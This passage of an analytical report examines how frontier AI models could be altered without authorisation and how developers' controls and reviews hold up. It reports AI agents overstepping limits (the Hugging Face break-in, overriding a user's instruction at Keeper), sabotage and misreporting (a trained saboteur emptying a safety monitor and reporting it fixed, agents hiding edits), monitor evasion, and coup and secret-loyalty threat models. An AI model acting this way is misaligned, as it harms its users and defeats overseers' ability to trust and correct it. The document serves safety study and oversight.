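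Outsiders who tried to warn OpenAI also had trouble. Hacktron's researchers told the Times that the company at first objected to their approach. In messages seen by the newspaper, its head of security called the effort they had gone to "pretty sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. When the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' chat histories on a compromised device, the report made no progress until the foundation's analyst contacted people he knew at OpenAI. The company fixed the flaw and paid $500.

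OpenAI told the Times that it takes security reports seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. It also acknowledged "a need to move faster". Much of the criticism comes from anonymous employees, who may have lost a reasonable argument about priorities. But the Times reporters saw some of the emails and messages themselves, and later events confirmed the warning about monitoring.

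The exchange with the executives fits Rasmussen's account of cost pressure well, but it doesn't show erosion in the strict sense. As with the CIA's network, most of the missing controls these employees describe sound like ones OpenAI had never put in place.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company may also avoid breaking its rules by changing them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company will protect its models as they become more dangerous. Its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights of models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

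Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 standard was meant to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them, which Anthropic called a minor revision. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could ask for temporary access.

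Eight days later, the company announced that it had put its ASL-3 protections into effect. Critics objected that it had quietly lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. They also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could ask for access, so outsiders couldn't judge how minor the change was.

The definition covers every employee who works with the weights or could ask to, however sophisticated they are. The ASL-3 standard dealt with theft, so the revision didn't withdraw any promise about tampering. Anthropic also already required two people to authorise access to the weights. But the company had stopped promising that its protections would hold against these employees, who are the best placed to alter the weights.

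Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made a larger change in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls it the policy's most significant update so far. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. It would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and also thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, according to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays a Time magazine report.

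Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the company's reasons. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became more capable, the dangers would be obvious and governments would be helping to put in place safeguards that one company could hardly manage alone. Some of those hopes were not met. The company also credited the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, which is an argument for binding commitments.

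The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it found reasonable, but he thought it more honest to drop the promises openly than to break them silently. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended the new version in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the policy had always allowed revisions, including if competitors made no similar promises. But one critic, replying on the LessWrong forum, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and inviting him to hold it to account.

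Both are probably right, since a policy can reserve the right to change while the people who explain it to outsiders leave that part out. Someone who has to rely on a developer for thirty years is safer going by the written terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so each lasted about four months on average. Many of the revisions may have been improvements, but any promise in such a document is unlikely to remain unchanged until 2056.

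Version 3.0 did help integrity in one way, by creating a public list of dated goals, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. The first goal is to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of the company's models. By July 2027 Anthropic wants to have made most of a long list of improvements that would protect model training as well as weights. By January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical development work, and to use AI to search them for signs of tampering by staff, intruders or models. These goals are closer to what preventing unauthorised changes requires than anything in the old standard on theft. But they are only goals, and the January one implies that the company didn't yet have such records in October 2026.

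### The tightening of 2026

Anthropic began moving people to security in early April, before that summer's incidents, as part of a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work where necessary. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left their work on training, and product teams paused most new features. The company also took two measures that would hinder a saboteur: it cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and it blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

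The transfers were temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during outside evaluations, where it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It conceded that the spring's work had missed evaluations, so meeting the exit criteria did not show that this weakness had been fixed.

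After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused for two weeks a major form of training for the models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. In August it admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. Under the new rules, staff are expected to stop an activity if the system raises a top-priority alarm about it and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. One of Reuters's sources said the executive now in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August.

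OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint that involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 areas of its services. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, which suggests real effort and a large backlog. Follow-up checks found that some repairs engineers had merged into the code had not reached all the machines running it. A developer that counted merged repairs would have overestimated its security. It could make the same mistake with a poisoned model if it replaced the model on most of its servers but not all.

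These figures come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company appears to have audited them. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's latest model soon got past some of the new safeguards and reached the internet in September. They also report that a review of older records found other such episodes that had gone unnoticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and then decided not to release the newest, GPT-6.1 Astra. Giving up a release is much more expensive than announcing a sprint, so that decision is probably the best evidence that the company's priorities had changed, at least for a while.

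Some signs suggest that the effort has continued. In early November, OpenAI said it planned another sprint and would work with Cathedral, the start-up that had just broken into its rival. It also more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional ones, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*. That is a marked improvement on $6,500, though OpenAI made the announcement after Reuters had asked for comment on its story.

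Anthropic's roadmap is more detailed because the company logs its changes. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a prototype of how its work would run under extreme security from mid-May to the end of September, so that staff could work on more general improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly finished the prototype but had given less attention to physical protection "in favor of other work". It had also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. During this work it began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems as tokens, which caught one harmless fault.

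The October log also records that Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of the data and rewards used in later training against its published principles for Claude. Staff stopped because the check found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching. A later repeat found nothing either.

This may well be a sensible use of people's time, and Anthropic disclosed what it had done and why. But a clean sample is weak evidence against deliberate poisoning. If someone hid 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 and reviewers read 1,000 at random, there would be an 8% chance that the sample contained none of them. If the 250 were among a million, the chance would be 78%. Reviewers would also have to recognise a poisoned example. The strongest reason to keep such a check is that it might deter an insider who knows about it, although the check's results wouldn't show that benefit.

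This evidence covers only a few months, from April to October at Anthropic and from August to early November at OpenAI. After Minot, the Air Force kept up its reforms for longer than that before its missile officers' cheating came to light. Nobody will know for several years whether either company's tighter controls will last.

### What selective disclosure hides

Nearly everything the public knows about these controls comes from voluntary company disclosures, employees who talked to reporters, or intruders who wanted credit. A hidden alteration to a model is unlikely to come out in any of these ways. The company can't disclose a change it hasn't found, and it may have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about one it has found. California's law requires a report on modified weights only when someone is hurt or killed.

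No one has confirmed a backdoor in a leading company's model, which is consistent with there having been none or quite a few. Suppose, for illustration, that the public eventually hears of one hidden alteration in twenty. If ten had happened across the industry, there would be a 60% chance that the public had heard of none of them. If 58 had happened, the chance would still be about 5%.

The companies can't be ranked fairly, because what outsiders know about each one depends partly on how much it and its former employees disclose. OpenAI has had more bad publicity than Google or Meta, which may reflect worse security or more former employees willing to talk. Anthropic looks careless partly because it published the fact that its reviewers had dismissed valid warnings, and a company that published nothing would avoid that criticism. The statements that no weights or source code were touched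 are also hard to assess, because they rely on logs that outsiders haven't seen.

Disclosure also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to investigators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of its confidentiality rules, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which cites the Associated Press. One of them said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out, but gave no further details. Whichever account is right, an engineer there who notices a skipped check now has a reason to hesitate before telling an outside investigator.

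## Whether AI agents that write and check the code help or harm

Employees can report a skipped check, but they do a shrinking share of the work that needs checking. AI companies are handing much of it to AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report described the share as a "large majority" of merged production code. In September Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a rating it made with its own models. Anthropic reported all these figures itself, and none shows how closely anyone read the code.

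### An insider with many copies

Besides writing programs, Anthropic's models generate training data for later models, monitor other agents on the company's systems and help assess whether newly trained models are safe, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A single model can therefore affect the training data, the training software and the evaluation tools. Separation of duties, described earlier, relies on different people guarding each of these. If copies of one model guard all three, a hidden fault in that model affects all three.

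This makes an agent an unusual kind of insider. In the earlier example, 40 people could change the training software, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of working for an attacker. The table shows the chance that there are enough bad insiders to make an unauthorised change, both for those 40 people and for 40 copies of a single model that has a 0.5% chance of a hidden fault.

| Approvals needed | 40 people | 40 copies of one model |
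|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

The copies are safer than people when a change needs only one or two approvals. But requiring more approvals quickly reduces the risk from people without reducing the risk from copies. The 0.5% figure is invented in both cases, and nobody has a good estimate of it for a model.

Agents can also write changes faster than engineers can review them. If 100 engineers submit 1,000 changes a week and each change takes 20 minutes to review, each engineer spends about 3.3 hours a week reviewing. If agents raise the number of changes to 8,000, that rises to nearly 27 hours. Engineers who still spent only 3.3 hours would have two and a half minutes for each change. Anthropic had the same problem with its training environments in spring 2026.

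AI agents have changed code without permission in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes agents that covertly altered code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs of one research scenario and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it edited files to make an experiment appear to work although the intended step had never happened. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce failures and warn that 20 runs per model can't support a general safety ranking. The results show that current models can do this, but are weak evidence of how often they do it in real work.

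Anthropic has told investors about the same danger. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports on the registration statement that the company filed in October 2026 before its planned share offering. In it, Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour by its models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, but Anthropic also states as fact that AI systems, including its own, have tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate or oversee models.

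### Anthropic's case that its models won't corrupt their successors

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on whether its models might sabotage its work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The routes in these reports include two that directly affect integrity. A model could hide a weakness in the company's code for a later, misaligned model to exploit, or poison the data used to train later models.

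Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged the overall risk "very low, but not completely negligible". They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. METR, which saw unpublished evidence, agreed that the risk was low. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it out where a monitor could read it.

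Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, argues that a model without dangerous goals has little reason to plant a backdoor for its successors. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goals, and Anthropic thought the model very unlikely to be able to hide them. Similar earlier models had been widely used without showing signs of dangerous goals, and Anthropic's researchers had found it hard to make a model consistently and subtly misaligned even when they tried. A model with dangerous goals would still need to get its work past the company's monitoring and security controls.

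This argument covers only goals that arise by accident, so Anthropic's conclusion addresses only part of what a developer has to worry about. The report excludes threats in which people's deliberate actions play a central role, and Anthropic concedes in it that it can't definitively rule out data poisoning or other intentional sabotage of training. According to NDTV (2026), the company also admits that it expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

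METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that code backdoors from Opus 4.6 added little catastrophic risk, but only "mostly" agreed about poisoned training data. Anthropic's argument about training data relied on its tests of the model's goals, and METR suspected that the model could recognise many of those tests as artificial and behave better in them. METR also found the evidence about the model's abilities thin. Much of it came from a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first said it probably could or already did, but changed their answers after the company followed up.

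Anthropic claimed in an early version of its report that poisoned data would "struggle to compete with ordinary training on any significant quantity of unpoisoned data". METR replied that this wasn't obviously true, and dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. Souly and colleagues found that adding more clean text didn't make the poisoned data less effective, which supports METR's doubt.

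METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against a reckless model, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the newest in the series, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to a LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), most of the report's argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine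 oversight on purpose. If that claim is right, the fact that Anthropic has seen no sabotage is good evidence that there has been none.

Anthropic also argues that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably need many attempts, and that its monitors would probably catch at least one. That chance depends heavily on how much of the work is monitored. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it recommended extending the monitoring of Claude's coding work inside Anthropic from 10% to nearly all of it. If a monitor detects 80% of the sabotage in the work it checks, but checks only a tenth of the work, it has an 8% chance of catching any one attempt. Over fifty independent attempts, it would have a 98% chance of catching at least one, but a single backdoor would escape 92% of the time, compared with 20% if the monitor checked all the work.

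Unlike the Opus 4.6 report, the August report considers misalignment that a person or an AI model engineers deliberately. It rates this risk as low because a backdoor would be hard to get past the company's checks and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong post criticises this reasoning as unsatisfying. The point about motive is particularly weak for secret loyalties, because an executive or a government could want a model's loyalty without wanting a catastrophe.

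METR's review of the August report adds only modest support. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported its claim about a different risk.

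### A test with known saboteurs

These reports rely on Anthropic's audits of new models, so Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such an audit would catch a saboteur. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work. To make a saboteur, they instructed this model to sabotage Anthropic, recorded its answers, and then trained a copy on those answers with the instruction removed. They made three saboteurs this way, two with instructions to be subtle and one with instructions to do as much damage as possible. They also gave one of the subtle saboteurs invented documents in which Claude turned against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically.

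The saboteurs deleted data, broke code and gave unhelpful answers when they worked on Anthropic's tasks. When one was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs to search for, then reported that the service was fixed. On most work unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs were hard to tell from harmless models, so ordinary customers might never have noticed anything wrong.

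An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations on the three saboteurs and two harmless models. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were which. He identified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and the harmless models less than 50%.

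Without Bowman, the agent identified only the most destructive saboteur. It had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its overall summaries left them out and its average scores hid them. If ten conversations out of 2,100 scored 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average would rise by only 0.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The harmless models in the test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages less useful. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have succeeded alone if it had compared the models with the released Sonnet 4.5.

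The main limitation, stated in the paper's title, is that the saboteurs were overt. The researchers hadn't trained them to hide from auditors or to recognise a test. If a model did only slightly worse work than it could, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, auditors would find no single incriminating conversation. The test gives good reason to think Anthropic would catch a careless saboteur, provided a person reads the worst transcripts.

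### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best-known case of a developer's agents getting out of control, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. Agents based on similar models are likely to respond to the same situation in similar ways, so they are much more likely than human employees to join a break-in in such large numbers.

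The most important question for the integrity of OpenAI's models is whether the agents altered anything inside OpenAI. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz says that the failures behind the attack included "an incidental corruption of the training pipeline". He is a commentator, not an investigator, and his phrase could cover anything from spoiled test scores to altered training code. It is not evidence that the agents changed the weights of a finished model. If he is right, agents can unintentionally damage the process that produces the next model. Signing the finished weights wouldn't protect against that damage, just as it doesn't protect against poisoned data.

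The attack also affected Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In its August report, Anthropic had argued that such extensive misalignment was unlikely in models that nobody had trained to misbehave. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic became less confident of this after the attack.

### What agents can do that reviewers can't

The large volume of new code is also a reason to use agents as reviewers, since they can read all of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached the internet by mistake during tests. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At two minutes per flagged transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 150 years to review them.

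Agents could also keep up some of the controls that people let lapse. An agent doesn't get bored with a 40-minute hash comparison or impatient to finish it. It could investigate every low-priority security alert, including the kind that led FireEye to the SolarWinds hackers, and trace every one-minute gap in a server log, even after twenty others have proved harmless.

A developer can test an agent much more thoroughly than it can test an employee. The rehearsals suggested earlier would give staff 20 unauthorised changes a year to catch, but an agent could review 3,000 planted changes before starting work. If the agent caught them all, the developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.9% of changes of that kind. The developer could repeat the test whenever it updated the agent.

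Agents can also recheck old work, which might shorten the time that unauthorised changes go undetected. When a better model comes out, a developer could have it read every change from the past five years. No company could spare the engineers to do that by hand.

Anthropic's search also shows how such reviews can fail. The company first used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. That search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth break-in among them, dating from January. A much larger search then found the same four and nothing else of similar severity. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice sabotage by its models when it overlooked these break-ins until OpenAI's troubles prompted a review. His objection is fair about the company's routine monitoring in the first half of 2026, but less so about the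 later search, which was far more thorough.

A monitor also has to withstand someone trying to defeat it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that a METR researcher, working inside Anthropic and playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's agent monitors with modest effort. It adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

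### A reviewer with the author's fault

Those planted changes test how well a reviewer spots ordinary tampering, but they don't show what it will do if it has the same backdoor as the agent that wrote the code. If a trigger makes one copy of a model insert a flaw, it may also make another copy approve it, even if that copy has an excellent record of catching planted changes. METR raised this possibility about Opus 4.6, pointing out that a signal that set off misbehaviour in working agents might also affect the monitors.

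Anthropic has already used Claude Opus 4.5 to check the training of its next model. Opus 4.5 scored each training environment for anything that might encourage a model to seek power, and no environment scored above 18 out of 100. The scan failed on 4% of the environments, so people did a basic review of those. An honest model could do this job well, and there is no sign that Opus 4.5 was dishonest. But a compromised model could have given low scores to environments that would encourage its successor to seek power.

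METR proposes using several different language models for important reviews and having people verify the results. If each model had a 0.5% chance of a hidden fault, the chance that two fully independent models were both faulty would be only 0.0025%. Full independence is unlikely, however, because developers collect many of the same web pages for training. If a tenth of each model's risk came from a shared source, the chance that both were faulty would be about 0.05%. That is about twenty times the chance with full independence, but still about a tenth of the chance when one model reviews its own work.

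If the model that writes the code and the model that checks it are both faulty, harmful code will get through only if their faults are compatible. A backdoor that a foreign state planted in one model wouldn't normally make a rival developer's model approve its work, unless the same state had tampered with both. Independently trained reviewers are therefore probably the best single defence against a shared hidden fault. However, using a competitor's model would expose the developer's most secret code to it. The developer could instead run an openly available model on its own machines, but that model might be less capable, and somebody could have tampered with it too. One of the developer's own older models would keep the code in-house, but it would be free of the tampering only if it had been trained beforehand.

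A public dispute in November 2026 shows how such a review might go. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports a complaint by Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. By his account, Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude in October to keep every preference that members had stated about looks unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed, but within two hours two of its helper agents had set aside preferences about ethnicity and skin tone as "protected". The rule later went into Keeper's software, and about 6.5% of the members who had stated preferences about looks lost all of them. In November another agent applied the same rule to a new task.

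Kozloski says he learned of this about five weeks after the deletion, when he had Google's Gemini 4 Neon audit the code. Neon, which was trained independently of Claude, had apparently found an unapproved change that Claude had described as a fix. But Kozloski had asked Neon whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and a model given that question may read bad intentions into ordinary errors. Neon also summarised the evidence that he published. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code. If the logs are accurate, agents overrode an instruction, which would be an unauthorised change whatever the reason.

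One of Claude's review agents had objected before the deletion, saying that a human should decide, but the agent making the repair went ahead anyway. Keeper apparently had nothing that could enforce the objection. An AI developer could set its code repository to hold any disputed change until a person had decided whether to allow it. If reviewing agents objected to 2% of the 8,000 weekly changes in the earlier example, and each objection took 20 minutes to settle, the 100 engineers would each spend about half an hour a week on disputes.

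## Who may authorise a change, and who can check them

If a repository holds disputed changes until a person decides, the protection depends on who that person is. At an AI company, that person has a boss, who can get a change he wants by approving it himself, declaring that this release doesn't need a review, or giving the reviewer's job to somebody more willing. The repository can enforce its two-person rule correctly and still not prevent this, because it checks only that two people on a list have agreed, and the boss controls the list.

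Suppose 40 engineers can approve a change, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to something improper if a senior executive asks. If the software picks the reviewer at random, the executive has a 10% chance of succeeding. If he can keep replacing the reviewer, his chance rises to 65% within ten requests and 98.5% within 40. But on average about nine engineers will refuse him, and each will know what he wanted.

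### What a leader could do with a loyal model

Banerjee and Aarne worry that a chief executive could use a secretly loyal model to influence public debate and government policy on a large scale, or to run agents that serve him personally. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what powerful executives do when nobody holds them to account. They also point out that news organisations and social media companies already enforce a house line, so it is hard to distinguish editorial standards from enforced loyalty. They see a danger from junior engineers too, who handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives.

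Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and enough refusals can stop them. AI systems that did this work would remove that obstacle. In their online summary, published by Forethought, they name leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and say a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Their argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

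Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers: AI workers that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people keeping the most powerful systems to themselves. Only the secret loyalties are clearly unauthorised changes. A head of state could lawfully order that military AI obey him alone, and a founder could keep the best model for himself without altering it, so even perfect integrity controls wouldn't prevent either.

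### Why a secret change might leak or fail

A leader who wants to alter a model secretly still needs help, because nobody can train a frontier model alone. If 20 people know about the change and each has a 5% chance a year of telling someone who can act on it, the secret has a 64% chance of getting out within a year and a 99% chance within five. If AI agents do most of the work and only two people know, the chances fall to 10% and 40%. Automating research therefore weakens this protection, even if the agents are honest.

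Volkswagen's fraud suggests that even large secrets can last. For more than five years, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Outside researchers, rather than an employee, exposed this by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. A model that behaved impartially only when it recognised an audit would be a close equivalent, and outsiders might likewise have to catch it by studying what it does in real use.

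AI agents might refuse to help with an unauthorised change, or leave evidence of it. An executive who asks an agent to plant a loyalty in a model has to describe it in fairly plain language, and the request will appear in a log. The log helps only if he can't delete it. To avoid a refusal, he could also choose a more obedient agent, since, as Delaney and colleagues note, people inside AI companies may use versions of models without the usual safety filters.

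The loyalty may not last either, because developers keep training their models, which could weaken it. The leader might have to plant it again in each new model and risk exposure each time. He would also want to test whether it had worked, and an auditor who guessed his test could run it too. A lasting secret loyalty is therefore hard to achieve at present, but a dormant backdoor would need less upkeep, and in the experiments described earlier, some backdoors survived a good deal of further training.

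### Companies and governments compared

| | Company | Government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Confidentiality agreements; staff who talk may lose their jobs | Classification; staff who talk may go to prison |
| Legal powers | Can dismiss staff and sue them | Can also prosecute, and can put pressure on suppliers |
| Staff vetting | Private background checks | Official investigations and security clearances |
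| Turnover of leaders | A founder with voting control may stay for decades | In a democracy, elections replace the people at the top |
| Commercial pressure | Strong | Weak, though other missions compete for attention |
| Independent review | Board, outside auditors, regulators and courts | Legislature, inspectors and courts, all hampered by secrecy |

A government agency would probably do better than a company against a hostile engineer, because it can vet its staff more thoroughly and doesn't have to keep customers happy. But it might do worse against its own leaders. A worried employee at a company can go to a regulator or the police, who can make the company open its files. An official who suspects the head of government has fewer places to go, and the investigators may report to the head of government.

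Elections help, because a new president has a strong reason to look for models loyal to the last one. But each new president might also want a change of his own, and the United States will have at least four presidents over 30 years if none serves more than eight years. A dictatorship would have a government's secrecy and legal powers but no regular change of leader.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argue that the US executive branch has little reason to look for models that are loyal to it. It has good reason to look for models that favour their developer or a foreign state, and the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency have people who can do so. But every government body now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, and its evaluations are classified.

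The executive also has considerable power over the developers. It awards their government contracts, controls exports of the chips they depend on, and can bring antitrust cases against them. Dillingham and colleagues cite the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts as an example of an administration using this kind of power. An appeals court found that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Dillingham and colleagues add that the executive might not need to ask for a biased model, because a company hoping for faster approval could guess what officials wanted.

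People within the executive branch still provide some protection, because agencies compete, career staff outlast presidents, and a military evaluator might be alarmed to find a model that put one politician ahead of the chain of command. That protection depends on whether these people are willing to report what they find and whether their superiors leave them in place.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

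A 2026 court case examined how much a supplier can alter a model after a government starts using it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

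In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which he signed on 3 March.

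Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. He also warned that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of doing this. Once it hands over a model, the Pentagon or a contractor runs it, and Anthropic can't reach the model, change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The delivered model doesn't change by itself, and the only way to update it is to replace it with a newly trained one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. The government produced no evidence against any of this.

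Michael's position changed within a week. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his statement of 24 March, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update and that live access to the model was "not DoW's true concern".

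The two sides therefore ended up fairly close on the technology. A supplier that hands over a frozen model can't alter the customer's copy, but it could tamper with the next version. The court relied partly on the Pentagon's own testing, and said the record contained no explanation of why that testing would miss hidden biases. Research on backdoors provides one. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers, so they could easily miss a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers. But any supplier's model could contain such a backdoor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic tampered with Claude Gov or planned to.

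On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court pointed out that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The case also shows how a leader can get around a review. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before such a designation. Michael assessed it instead, and dated his memo three days after Hegseth had announced the result.

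On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected Anthropic's challenge to a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas this one covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. The majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company couldn't touch the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority did not require hostile intent, while the dissenting judge would have required malice.

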